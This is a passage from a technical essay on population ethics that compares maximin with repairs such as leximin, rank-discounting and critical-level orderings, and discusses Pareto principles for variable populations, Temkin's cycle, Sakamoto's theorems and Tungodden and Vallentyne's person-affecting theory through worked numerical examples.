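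Arrhenius's version and Sakamoto's both imply the reversed repugnant conclusion, since they rank one person at 10 above any number of people at 9.99. Asheim and Zuber think this disqualifies Arrhenius's version. Maximin gives the same ranking, so restoring strong Pareto in this way does not answer the objection that maximin ranks one slightly happier person above billions of others.

### Sakamoto's Theorem 5

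Theorem 5 states that some ordering avoids the weak repugnant and weak sadistic conclusions while meeting anonymity, Pigou-Dalton transfer, strong Pareto and weak existence of critical levels. These conditions imply all those of Theorem 6 except extended continuity, since Pigou-Dalton transfer implies minimal equity. If Theorem 5 were true, dropping extended continuity would be enough to avoid the impossibility.

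Sakamoto's proof offers a version of leximin as an example. This ordering adds people to the smaller population, at the highest welfare level already found in it, until the two populations are the same size, and then compares them by leximin. Sakamoto writes that the ordering meets all the conditions "by definition", but it does not avoid the weak sadistic conclusion.

- It ranks (5, 6) above (5), because (5, 6) is better than (5, 5).
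- If a person at 10 joins both, we have to compare (5, 6, 10) with (5, 10). The smaller population becomes (5, 10, 10), which is better because its second worst-off person is at 10 rather than 6.

Adding the better group therefore gives the worse result, which the condition forbids. Arrhenius's version fails in the same way. With a critical level of 10, it ranks (20, 30) above (20) but ranks (20, 40) above (20, 30, 40).

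The theorem fails along with its example, because no ordering can meet all the conditions. To see why, suppose that 2 is a critical level of (4, 6), so that (4, 6) ∼ (4, 6, 2).

1. By strong Pareto, (4, 6, 3) and (4, 6, 2.5) are both better than (4, 6, 2), and hence better than (4, 6).
2. Add a person at 100. To avoid the weak sadistic conclusion, (4, 6, 2.5, 100) must be at least as good as (4, 6, 100). By strong Pareto, (4, 6, 3, 100) is better than (4, 6, 2.5, 100), so it is also better than (4, 6, 100).
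3. Now suppose that adding a person at 3 to (100) made it worse. Then (100) would be better than (100, 3), and adding people at 4 and 6 to both would make (4, 6, 100) at least as good as (4, 6, 3, 100). This contradicts step 2, so adding a person at 3 does not make (100) worse.
4. The same reasoning works for every other profile, so we can keep adding people at 3. After 970 additions, minimal equity and strong Pareto make 971 people at 3.1 better than one person at 100, as in the proof of Theorem 4.

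We could have started with any population of good lives in place of (100), so the ordering implies the weak repugnant conclusion. The argument works for any critical level and never uses continuity. Theorem 5 is therefore false, and Theorem 6 still holds without continuity if we assume anonymity. The public record of Sakamoto's paper lists only the January 2025 version and no later correction.

Maximin is more interesting than Sakamoto's dismissal suggests. It shows that giving up strong Pareto avoids Theorem 6, whereas giving up continuity does not. Any revision of maximin that restores strong Pareto while keeping minimal equity and some critical level implies either the weak repugnant conclusion or the weak sadistic conclusion. Critical-level leximin implies the weak repugnant conclusion. The rule that compares minimums first and breaks ties by the sum implies the weak sadistic conclusion.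 This rule ranks (5) above (4, 100), but adding a person at 1 to both reverses the ranking, because the minimums are then equal and the sums are 6 and 105.

### Rank-discounting

Asheim and Zuber propose an ordering that keeps both strong Pareto and continuity. We list people from the worst-off upward and give each a smaller weight than the one before. In its general form, the score of a profile is

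β(g(u₁) − g(c)) + β²(g(u₂) − g(c)) + β³(g(u₃) − g(c)) + …,

where u₁ is the lowest level, u₂ the second lowest, and so on. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1, c is a critical-level parameter of zero or more, and g is an increasing, continuous function that converts welfare into value.

In the simplest case, β is 1/2, c is zero and g leaves welfare unchanged. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The profile (1, 2, 2) scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, while (1, 100, 100) scores 0.5 + 25 + 12.5 = 38. Every weight is positive, so a gain to anyone raises the score if nobody loses.

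Rank-discounting gives the worst-off person the largest weight but not absolute priority. Maximin and leximin both rank (4, 4) above (1, 99). Rank-discounting with these weights ranks (1, 99) higher, because it scores 25.25 and (4, 4) scores 3.

Rank-discounting avoids the repugnant conclusion because the weights never add up to more than 1. Any number of people at 5 together score less than 5, while one person at 10 scores 5. The same reasoning rules out the weak repugnant conclusion, since one person at twice any positive level scores more than any number of people at that level.

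When everyone in a population has the same positive level, these weights give the same rankings as size-weighted maximin with weights 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Rank-discounting therefore avoids the reversed repugnant conclusion but, like that ordering, implies something close to it.

### The person in the middle

Asheim and Zuber characterize rank-discounting with seven axioms, two of which are restricted forms of independence. Under the first, adding the same person to two populations of equal size must not change their ranking if no one in either is better off than she is. Under the second, adding the same person to any two populations must not change their ranking if no one in either is worse off than she is. Someone long dead who had the worst life in history therefore doesn't affect the ranking, which is a clear improvement on maximin.

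Adding people at levels in between can change the ranking, however. Ten people at 1 score about 0.999, and one person at 1.9 scores 0.95, so the ten are better. If a person at 1.5 joins both, the larger population scores about 0.9998 and the smaller one 1.225, so the ranking reverses. The newcomer ranks eleventh in the larger population, where she gets very little weight, but is the worst-off in the smaller one. This is an instance of the weak sadistic conclusion.

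Rank-discounting also implies the original sadistic conclusion, which maximin avoids. Suppose one person is at 100. Adding a person at −1 gives a score of 24.5, while adding two people at 1 gives 13.25. The person at 100 ranks third with the two good lives added, rather than second with the bad life added, which halves her weight.

Asheim and Zuber consider nine principles and find that rank-discounting meets all except mere addition, if the function g meets certain conditions. Arrhenius's version of leximin meets seven, and average utilitarianism meets four. Their list covers the very sadistic conclusion, on which any population of terrible lives is better than some population of good lives, but not the original or weak sadistic conclusions. Rank-discounting and maximin both avoid the very sadistic conclusion.

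The next table compares the repairs with maximin on the conditions that separate them. The critical level for critical-level leximin is positive.

| Ordering | Strong Pareto | Extended continuity | Original sadistic conclusion | Weak sadistic conclusion | Weak repugnant conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | fails | meets | avoids, sometimes by a tie | avoids, sometimes by a tie | avoids |
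| Minimum first, then the sum | meets | fails | avoids strictly | implies | avoids |
| Critical-level leximin | meets | fails | avoids strictly | avoids strictly | implies |
| Leximin filled at own highest level | meets | fails | avoids strictly | implies | avoids |
| Rank-discounting | meets | meets | implies | implies | avoids |

Any of the repairs that give up continuity will remove maximin's ties between good and bad additions. Rank-discounting also removes them, but it sometimes ranks the bad addition higher, which is arguably worse than a tie.

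### Copies and large populations

Rank-discounting also violates replication invariance. Sakamoto and Mori (2021), in *A Class of Acceptable and Practical Social Welfare Orderings with Variable Population*, illustrate this with the populations (2, 4) and (1, 6), which both score 2 with weights 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Doubling each population breaks the tie, since (2, 2, 4, 4) scores 2.25 and (1, 1, 6, 6) scores 1.875. Sakamoto and Mori prefer weights that depend on a person's relative position, so that the best-off 1 per cent have the same influence in a population of a hundred as in one of ten thousand.

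Doubling favours the profile with the higher minimum because it moves weight towards the worst-off. In (1, 6), the person at 6 has a third of the total weight, but in the doubled profile the two people at 6 together have only a fifth. Asheim and Zuber prove that whenever leximin ranks one profile above another, rank-discounting ranks them the same way once both have been copied enough times.

Unaffected people can have a similar effect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) examines how orderings behave when a large background population exists whatever we do. In one of its examples, we can add either two people at 99 or one at 98 and one at 1,000. With a discount factor of 1/2, the second pair is much better on its own, scoring 299 against 74.25. But if ten people at 100 already exist, adding the first pair is better, because the person at 1,000 then ranks twelfth and has a weight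 of only 1/4,096.

More generally, as the background population grows, rank-discounting approaches critical-level leximin, with a critical level equal to the highest level in the background. This holds for newcomers whose levels are suitably spread among those in the background. So although rank-discounting was designed to avoid giving absolute priority to the worse off, it comes close to doing so when the background population is large.

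The high critical level leads to what *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* calls the snobbish conclusion. Suppose a million people are at 1 and a hundred are at 100. Adding a person at 99 makes this population worse, although its average is only about 1, and it is still worse if any number of people at 1,000 are added with her. The hundred people at 100 each move down one place in the ranking, so their welfare gets less weight, and this loss outweighs everything the newcomers contribute. The paper describes this result as "crazy", since it depends neither on average welfare nor on inequality in any ordinary sense.

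A discount factor closer to 1 delays these effects, but the paper cites an estimate that about a hundred billion people have ever lived. If the factor is 0.999999, a person's weight halves about every 693,000 places, so the median person in history has about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰ times the weight of the worst-off. A factor close enough to 1 to prevent this would make the ordering almost utilitarian for much smaller populations. Asheim and Zuber prove that critical-level utilitarianism is the limit as the factor approaches 1.

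Weights need not fall by a constant factor. The economist Marcus Pivato has studied a wider family of rank-additive orderings, where a person's contribution can depend on both her level and her rank. Sakamoto lists these orderings among the acceptable ways to avoid the weak repugnant conclusion by giving up independence.

But changing how fast the weights fall leads to a dilemma. Asheim and Zuber (2018) consider orderings that add up everyone's value above a critical level, weighted by rank. If the weights have a finite sum, as in rank-discounting, a slight gain to the worst-off person can justify large losses to many others. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, suppose one person is at 1, thirty are at 2 and a million are at 100. Raising the first person by 0.001 then outweighs lowering all of the million to 3.

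If the sum of the weights has no limit, as when they fall towards a positive floor instead of zero, the ordering implies either the repugnant or the very sadistic conclusion. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that an ordering with such a floor approaches total utilitarianism as the background population grows, provided that no newcomer is worse off than everyone in the background.

### Strict preference without weight

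Strong Pareto requires an ordering to count every gain that harms nobody, but it sets no minimum on how much the gain must count. An extreme version of adding up welfare shows how little is enough. Suppose a person at level u contributes

1 − 10^(−10u),

and we rank profiles by the sum of these contributions. A person at 0 contributes nothing, and someone with a life worth living contributes more the better off she is, though never more than 1. This ordering is continuous and meets anonymity, Pigou-Dalton transfer and strong Pareto.

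It therefore ranks (1, 100, 100) above (1, 2, 2). But moving the second and third people from 2 to 100 raises the sum by only 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Raising the first person from 1 to 1.00000000001 adds slightly more, so (1.00000000001, 2, 2) ranks above (1, 100, 100). A gain of a hundred-billionth of a unit to the worst-off person thus outweighs gains of 98 units to each of the other two.

Unlike leximin, the ordering does not give the worst-off absolute priority. If enough people rise from 2 to 100, their gains make up for a loss to the person at 1. But to make up for a loss of 0.01, about 2.6 billion people would have to gain.

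When populations differ in size, the ordering comes close to critical-level leximin with a critical level of zero. The Atkinson rules that Subramanian considers also come close to critical-level leximin when λ is very low. One person at 100 contributes almost 1, while two people at 0.1 contribute 0.9 each, so the two-person population is better. The ordering also implies the repugnant conclusion, which maximin avoids.

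Sakamoto's objection therefore combines two separate complaints. One is that maximin permits waste, since it is indifferent between (1, 2, 2) and (1, 100, 100). Giving any positive weight to the gains of the better-off answers this complaint, because these gains don't have to outweigh anyone else's.

The other complaint is that maximin neglects people who are not the worst-off. Strong Pareto does not rule out this neglect, and leximin satisfies the condition without correcting it. Leximin still ranks a gain of a hundred-billionth of a unit for the worst-off person above gains of 98 units for each of two better-off people, which should hardly reassure someone who thinks the larger gains matter a great deal.

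Even minimal aggregation, the principle that a small enough loss to one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough, does not guarantee that the others' gains get much weight. Leximin fails this condition. The extreme sum meets it, but only lets the first person in (1, 2, 2) lose 0.000000000008 if the others rise to 100. To guarantee more weight, a condition would have to limit how many people must gain, or how much they must gain, to make up for a given loss. Arrhenius proposes such a condition, which the extreme sum fails: some fixed number of people with very large gains can always make up for a slight loss. But a condition of this kind requires a meaningful measure of gains and losses, whereas strong Pareto, like maximin, requires only comparisons of levels.

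## Efficiency when different people exist

Suppose Ann will exist whatever we do, but Ben may never exist. In the first outcome, Ann is at level 3 and Ben is at level 1. In the second, Ann is at level 2 and Ben never exists. Strong Pareto does not rank these outcomes, because it applies only to populations of the same size. Maximin ranks the second higher because its lowest level is 2 rather than 1. It does so even though Ann, the only person who exists in both outcomes, is better off in the first.

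Whether this is a failure of efficiency depends on how we treat Ben. Each position in a list now belongs to a particular possible person, so the two outcomes are (3, 1) and (2, absent).

### Pareto plus

In 1978, the philosopher R. I. Sikora proposed extending strong Pareto to populations of different sizes. Under his principle, Pareto plus, adding a person with a life worth living is an improvement if nobody else is affected. This is stronger than the mere addition principle, which requires only that adding such a person not make things worse. Total utilitarianism meets Pareto plus. Maximin violates it in every case, because it never counts an extra person as an improvement.

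Blackorby and colleagues prove that Pareto plus, anonymity, minimal equity and minimal increasing together imply the repugnant conclusion. Suppose we start with ten people at 100 and add 1,981 people at 0.5. Each addition is an improvement by Pareto plus. The average level is now just under 1, so minimal equity and minimal increasing make 1,991 people at 1 better still, as in the proof of Theorem 4.

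The same steps work for any starting population and any positive level in place of 1. Maximin meets the other three conditions and avoids the repugnant conclusion, so it must violate Pareto plus somewhere. But a criterion can avoid the repugnant conclusion without violating Pareto plus everywhere. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 1 does so, because it still counts adding anyone above 1 as an improvement.

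An ordering can keep Pareto plus and avoid the repugnant conclusion if it gives up minimal equity. In 1991 the philosopher Theodore Sider described one that he called geometrism. Among people with positive levels, it gives the best-off the most weight, for example 1, then 1/2, then 1/4. With these weights, any number of people at level 1 score less than 2 in total, and adding a good life always raises the score. But (15, 5) scores 17.5 and (10, 10) scores 15, so the ordering favours inequality among good lives.

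Blackorby and colleagues also object that Pareto plus seems to assume that people who never exist have interests. A supporter could reply that the judgment is about the world, not about whether the extra person gains. But strong Pareto is attractive because particular people are better off, and on this reply Pareto plus lacks that feature.

Pareto principles can also lead to the repugnant conclusion. Francis (2023) derives a version of it by combining them with very minimal principles of prudence, which concern what is good for a single person.

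### A-efficiency and P-efficiency

In 2007, the economists Mikhail Golosov, Larry Jones and Michèle Tertilt proposed two further criteria, each of which starts from a notion of dominance. *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation* (Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears, 2022) explains and criticises both.

- One outcome A-dominates another if, among the people alive in both, someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off.
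- P-dominance makes the same comparison for everyone who might exist, and assigns a fixed welfare level to not existing.

An outcome is A-efficient if no feasible outcome A-dominates it, and P-efficient if none P-dominates it. If nonexistence counts as zero, (3, 1) dominates (2, absent) in both senses. Maximin prefers (2, absent), so it conflicts with both criteria.

If not existing counts as a level of zero, P-dominance implies Pareto plus. Any ordering that satisfies P-dominance, anonymity, minimal equity and minimal increasing therefore implies the repugnant conclusion. Choosing a higher level leads to a similar result. If not existing counts as 10, for example, adding people at 10.05 is always an improvement. By the same averaging argument, enough people at 10.1 are better than any population of good lives, which is the weak repugnant conclusion. Any ordering that meets the other three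 conditions and avoids the weak repugnant conclusion, as maximin does, must therefore violate P-dominance at every such level.

P-dominance also gives little guidance on population size. Kuruc and colleagues point out that a smaller population can never P-dominate a larger one if everyone in the larger one has a life better than not existing. One person at 100 does not P-dominate a billion people at 1, even if she is among them, because the others would each lose 1.

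A-dominance has the opposite fault, because it ignores how newcomers fare. *Efficiency and endogenous fertility* (Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez, 2019) studies families in which parents decide how many children to have. It proves that in every A-efficient outcome, the youngest members of each family must devote most of their income to the welfare of the family's founder. If people care about only a limited number of generations after them, this leaves some descendants with almost nothing.

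Suppose a parent and her first child are both at 5. Having a second child would raise the parent to 6, but the second child would be at −50. Then (6, 5, −50) A-dominates (5, 5, absent). Maximin, total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism all rank the smaller family higher, which is clearly right even though it violates A-dominance.

Pérez-Nievas and colleagues prefer Millian efficiency, which uses A-dominance only to compare outcomes in which everyone in the same generation is equally well off, so parents cannot gain by treating a new child worse than her siblings. They show that, under certain conditions, the same outcomes are P-efficient if the level assigned to an unborn child depends on how well off her living siblings are. We could then hold, for example, that adding a child is no improvement if she is worse off than her siblings are on average. Maximin is stricter because it never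 counts adding a child as an improvement.

Both of Golosov, Jones and Tertilt's criteria also depend on who counts as the same person. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues imagine parents who have one child, Alex, and leave her everything. If the first-born is the same person whenever she is born, this outcome may be A-efficient, because a second child would reduce Alex's inheritance. But if a child born in a different month is a different person, the parents could have two other children instead and divide the inheritance equally. Alex would never exist, so her loss wouldn't enter the comparison.

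Kuruc and colleagues consider this a serious problem in practice. A different sperm and egg produce a different person, so almost any large policy eventually changes who is born. A-efficiency then covers only people already conceived or soon to be conceived, while nearly every outcome is P-efficient, because any change would prevent someone's existence. Maximin avoids this problem by comparing levels regardless of whose they are.

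### Temkin's cycle

Criteria that consider only people who exist in both outcomes can also rank outcomes in a circle. The philosopher Larry Temkin gave an example in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987), which Sakamoto presents with three possible people:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1 | absent |
| v | 1 | absent | 2 |
| w | absent | 2 | 1 |

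The cycle comes from a condition that Sakamoto calls extended Pareto. Like A-dominance, it ranks one outcome above another if someone is better off in the first and nobody who exists in both is worse off in the first. Only person 1 exists in both u and v, and she is better off in u, so u is better than v. Likewise, v is better than w because of person 3, and w is better than u because of person 2.

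Maximin ranks all three outcomes as equally good because the lowest level in each is 1. Every anonymous ordering does the same, since each outcome contains one person at 2 and one at 1.

Kuruc and colleagues give an example without this symmetry, comparing the outcomes (10, 10, absent), (9, absent, 9) and (absent, 11, 0). A-dominance ranks the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Maximin, total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism all rank the outcomes from best to worst in the order listed. They contradict only the last of A-dominance's rankings, which is based on person 2's gain of one unit and doesn't take into account that person 3 is at 0.

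Extended Pareto and maximin sometimes give the same ranking. Sakamoto notes that extended Pareto ranks one person at slightly more than 10 above any number of people at 10, if she exists in both populations. He considers this extremely irrational. Maximin implies the same ranking.

Temkin responded by questioning transitivity, and Sakamoto describes him as arguing that we should abandon it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Temkin's later book *Rethinking the Good* makes the weaker claim that we might have to abandon it, because some principle that now seems obvious must be false. But a cycle is a problem even for someone who doesn't insist on transitivity, because if u, v and w are the only options, each is worse than one of the others.

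### Near-unanimous support

Each comparison in Temkin's cycle depends on one person out of three, so a natural response is to require wider agreement. In the November 2024 version of his paper, Sakamoto examines such a condition for some fixed number n of possible people, where n is at least 2. One outcome must be better than another if n − 1 people exist in both and are better off in the first, and the remaining person either isn't worse off in the first or is absent from at least one of the outcomes.

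He proves that no acyclic ranking can meet even this condition. A ranking is acyclic if, whenever each outcome in a chain is better than the next, the last is not better than the first. Acyclicity is much weaker than transitivity, and the theorem does not assume completeness either.

With two possible people, the proof needs four outcomes:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Lowest level | Total | Average |
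|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | absent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| D | absent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ann is better off in A than in B, and better off in B than in C. Ben is better off in C than in D, and better off in D than in A. In each comparison, the other person is absent from one of the two outcomes. The condition therefore ranks A above B, B above C, C above D, and D above A.

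The method works for any number of people, so support can come much closer to unanimity than the single supporter in the two-person case. For four possible people, Sakamoto's cycle has eight outcomes, beginning with (6, 4, 2, absent), (5, 3, 1, 7) and (4, 2, absent, 6). At each step, everyone who exists in both outcomes loses one unit. A person who has fallen to 1 is absent from the next outcome and returns at 7 in the one after that. Her large gain is never counted under the condition, because she is absent just before she returns, but all the small losses are. With a thousand possible people, the cycle has 2,000 outcomes and each comparison has 999 supporters.

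The cycle remains even if we limit the condition to people with middling lives, because the levels can be as close together as we like. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 50.01, 50.02 and 50.03 produces the same cycle. Sakamoto constructs similar cycles outside population ethics, among people who all exist but cannot compare some of the lives open to them, such as life as a scholar and life as an artist.

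Maximin violates the condition by ranking B above A and D above C, but agrees with it that B is better than C and D is better than A. Total utilitarianism violates the condition in the two comparisons where maximin agrees with it, and agrees with it in the other two. Average utilitarianism ranks all four outcomes as equally good, so it violates the condition in every comparison. No anonymous ordering can agree with the condition in more than two of the four comparisons. A and C contain the same levels, so an anonymous ordering must rank them as equally good, and if it ranks A above B, it cannot also rank B above C.

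Sakamoto objects that any acyclic ranking gives one person's absence a kind of veto over everyone else's preferences. He proves that an anonymous and acyclic ranking must give every individual such a veto if we cannot compare different people's welfare. Maximin compares people's welfare levels, so this result does not apply to it. For example, maximin ranks (3, 2.5) above (2, absent), even though Ben is absent from the latter. It ranks (3, 1) below (2, absent) because Ben would be worse off in (3, 1) than Ann is in (2, absent).

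Sakamoto considers several solutions and finds none satisfactory. One is to let people's own preferences determine whether existing is better for them. This can favour replacing rich people who wish they had never existed with poor people who are barely glad to exist.

Another option is to leave some populations unranked. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) develop rankings in which one population is at least as good as another of a different size only if its critical-level utilitarian value exceeds the other's by a set margin. With a critical level of zero and a margin of 3, A and B would be unranked, because their totals differ by only 2. This avoids the cycle but gives no answer about whether to create Ben.

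### Near-unanimous indifference

Sakamoto's second theorem concerns ties. Suppose that all but one of n possible people are equally well off in two outcomes, and the last is either equally well off too or absent from at least one of them. It may seem that the outcomes should be equally good. With two people, this gives the chain

(5, 5) ∼ (absent, 5) ∼ (6, 5) ∼ (6, absent) ∼ (6, 6).

If ties are transitive, (5, 5) and (6, 6) are equally good, which contradicts weak Pareto. Under maximin, every tie in the chain holds except the third, because (6) has a higher minimum than (6, 5). Under average utilitarianism, only the first and last ties hold, and under total utilitarianism, none do.

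The theorem bears on a popular view that Kuruc and colleagues quote from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Suppose that adding a person at 5 or at 6 were neutral for every population. Then (5) would be as good as (5, 6), which would be as good as (6), but minimal increasing implies that (6) is better than (5). So no range of levels can be neutral for all populations, even if we require only minimal increasing and anonymity.

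Kuruc and colleagues report the philosopher John Broome's stronger result that a complete and transitive ordering that meets the Pareto principle for fixed populations cannot be neutral in this way. Maximin, which fails strong Pareto, has a range of critical levels for every population, so it is often neutral about adding happy people. Unfortunately, it is also often neutral about making existing people happier.

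### Asking who is wronged

In *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) ask which available options are just, rather than trying to rank populations. They hold that an option is unjust only if it wrongs someone. An option cannot wrong a person who never exists in it, or a person for whom it is the best option available.

For a fixed population, their theory puts efficiency before equality. It rules out any option that another dominates, even if the dominance appears only after rearranging the levels among people, and then selects the most equal of the rest. If different people may exist, this would make (absent, 3, 1) unjust when (2, 2, absent) is available, because the latter is more equal. But (absent, 3, 1) wrongs nobody, since the first person doesn't exist in it, the second would have less in the alternative, and the third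 wouldn't exist there.

Tungodden and Vallentyne therefore apply their theory in rounds, counting non-existence as zero when they check for dominance.

1. Among the options still undecided, find the most equal of those that no other dominates. These are just.
2. Reject any undecided option in which someone is worse off than she would be in an option already found just.
3. Repeat until no options are left.

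They illustrate this with five options:

| Option | Result | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 7, absent) | just, first round | 5 |
| (9, 3, absent) | unjust, as person 2 could have 7 | 3 |
| (absent, 8, 4) | just, second round | 4 |
| (absent, 9, 3) | unjust, as person 3 could have 4 | 3 |
| (9, absent, 2) | unjust, as person 3 could have 4 | 2 |

Maximin also ranks the two just options highest, but its verdict on Ann and Ben differs from the theory's. If the choice is between (3, 1) and (2, absent), only (3, 1) is just under the theory, because Ann could have 3 rather than 2. If all four outcomes in Sakamoto's cycle are available, only (3, 1) and (1, 3) are just. The procedure gives an answer because it selects options without ranking every pair. Tungodden and Vallentyne doubt that a ranking based on who is affected could avoid cycles without leaving a great many outcomes unranked.

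A drawback of their approach is that its verdicts depend on people's identities. Suppose (3, 3, absent) is available. Then (3, 1, absent) is unjust, because person 2 could have had 3 instead of 1. The outcome (absent, 3, 1) also contains one person at 3 and one at 1, but it is just, because person 2 already has 3 and person 3 would otherwise not exist.

Vallentyne and Tungodden also disagree about some cases. Suppose we can have four people at 9, or the same four plus a fifth, with all five at 1. The procedure permits both. Vallentyne is inclined to add a condition that rules out the larger population, because the original four would be much worse off. Tungodden is inclined not to, because the condition would also rule out five people at 99 when one of them could exist alone at 100. Maximin ranks the smaller population higher in both cases.

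The theory is much more definite about fixed populations. Tungodden and Vallentyne consider (1, 2, 2) unjust if the same three people could have had (1, 100, 100), even though (1, 2, 2) is more equal by most measures. Maximin does not rank (1, 100, 100) as better.

Maximin's failure of strong Pareto counts against it in a way that its ranking of (2, absent) above (3, 1) does not. To compare outcomes with different people, we have to decide how to treat someone who is absent from one of them, and no acyclic ranking can always place higher the outcome that is better for those who exist in both. In (1, 2, 2) and (1, 100, 100), nobody is absent, and rival orderings such as leximin rank the second higher. Supporters of maximin can reply that strong Pareto conflicts with the other conditions of Sakamoto's Theorem 6. But they then have to show that satisfying those conditions justifies treating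 a gain of 98 units for each of two people, with no loss to anyone else, as no improvement.
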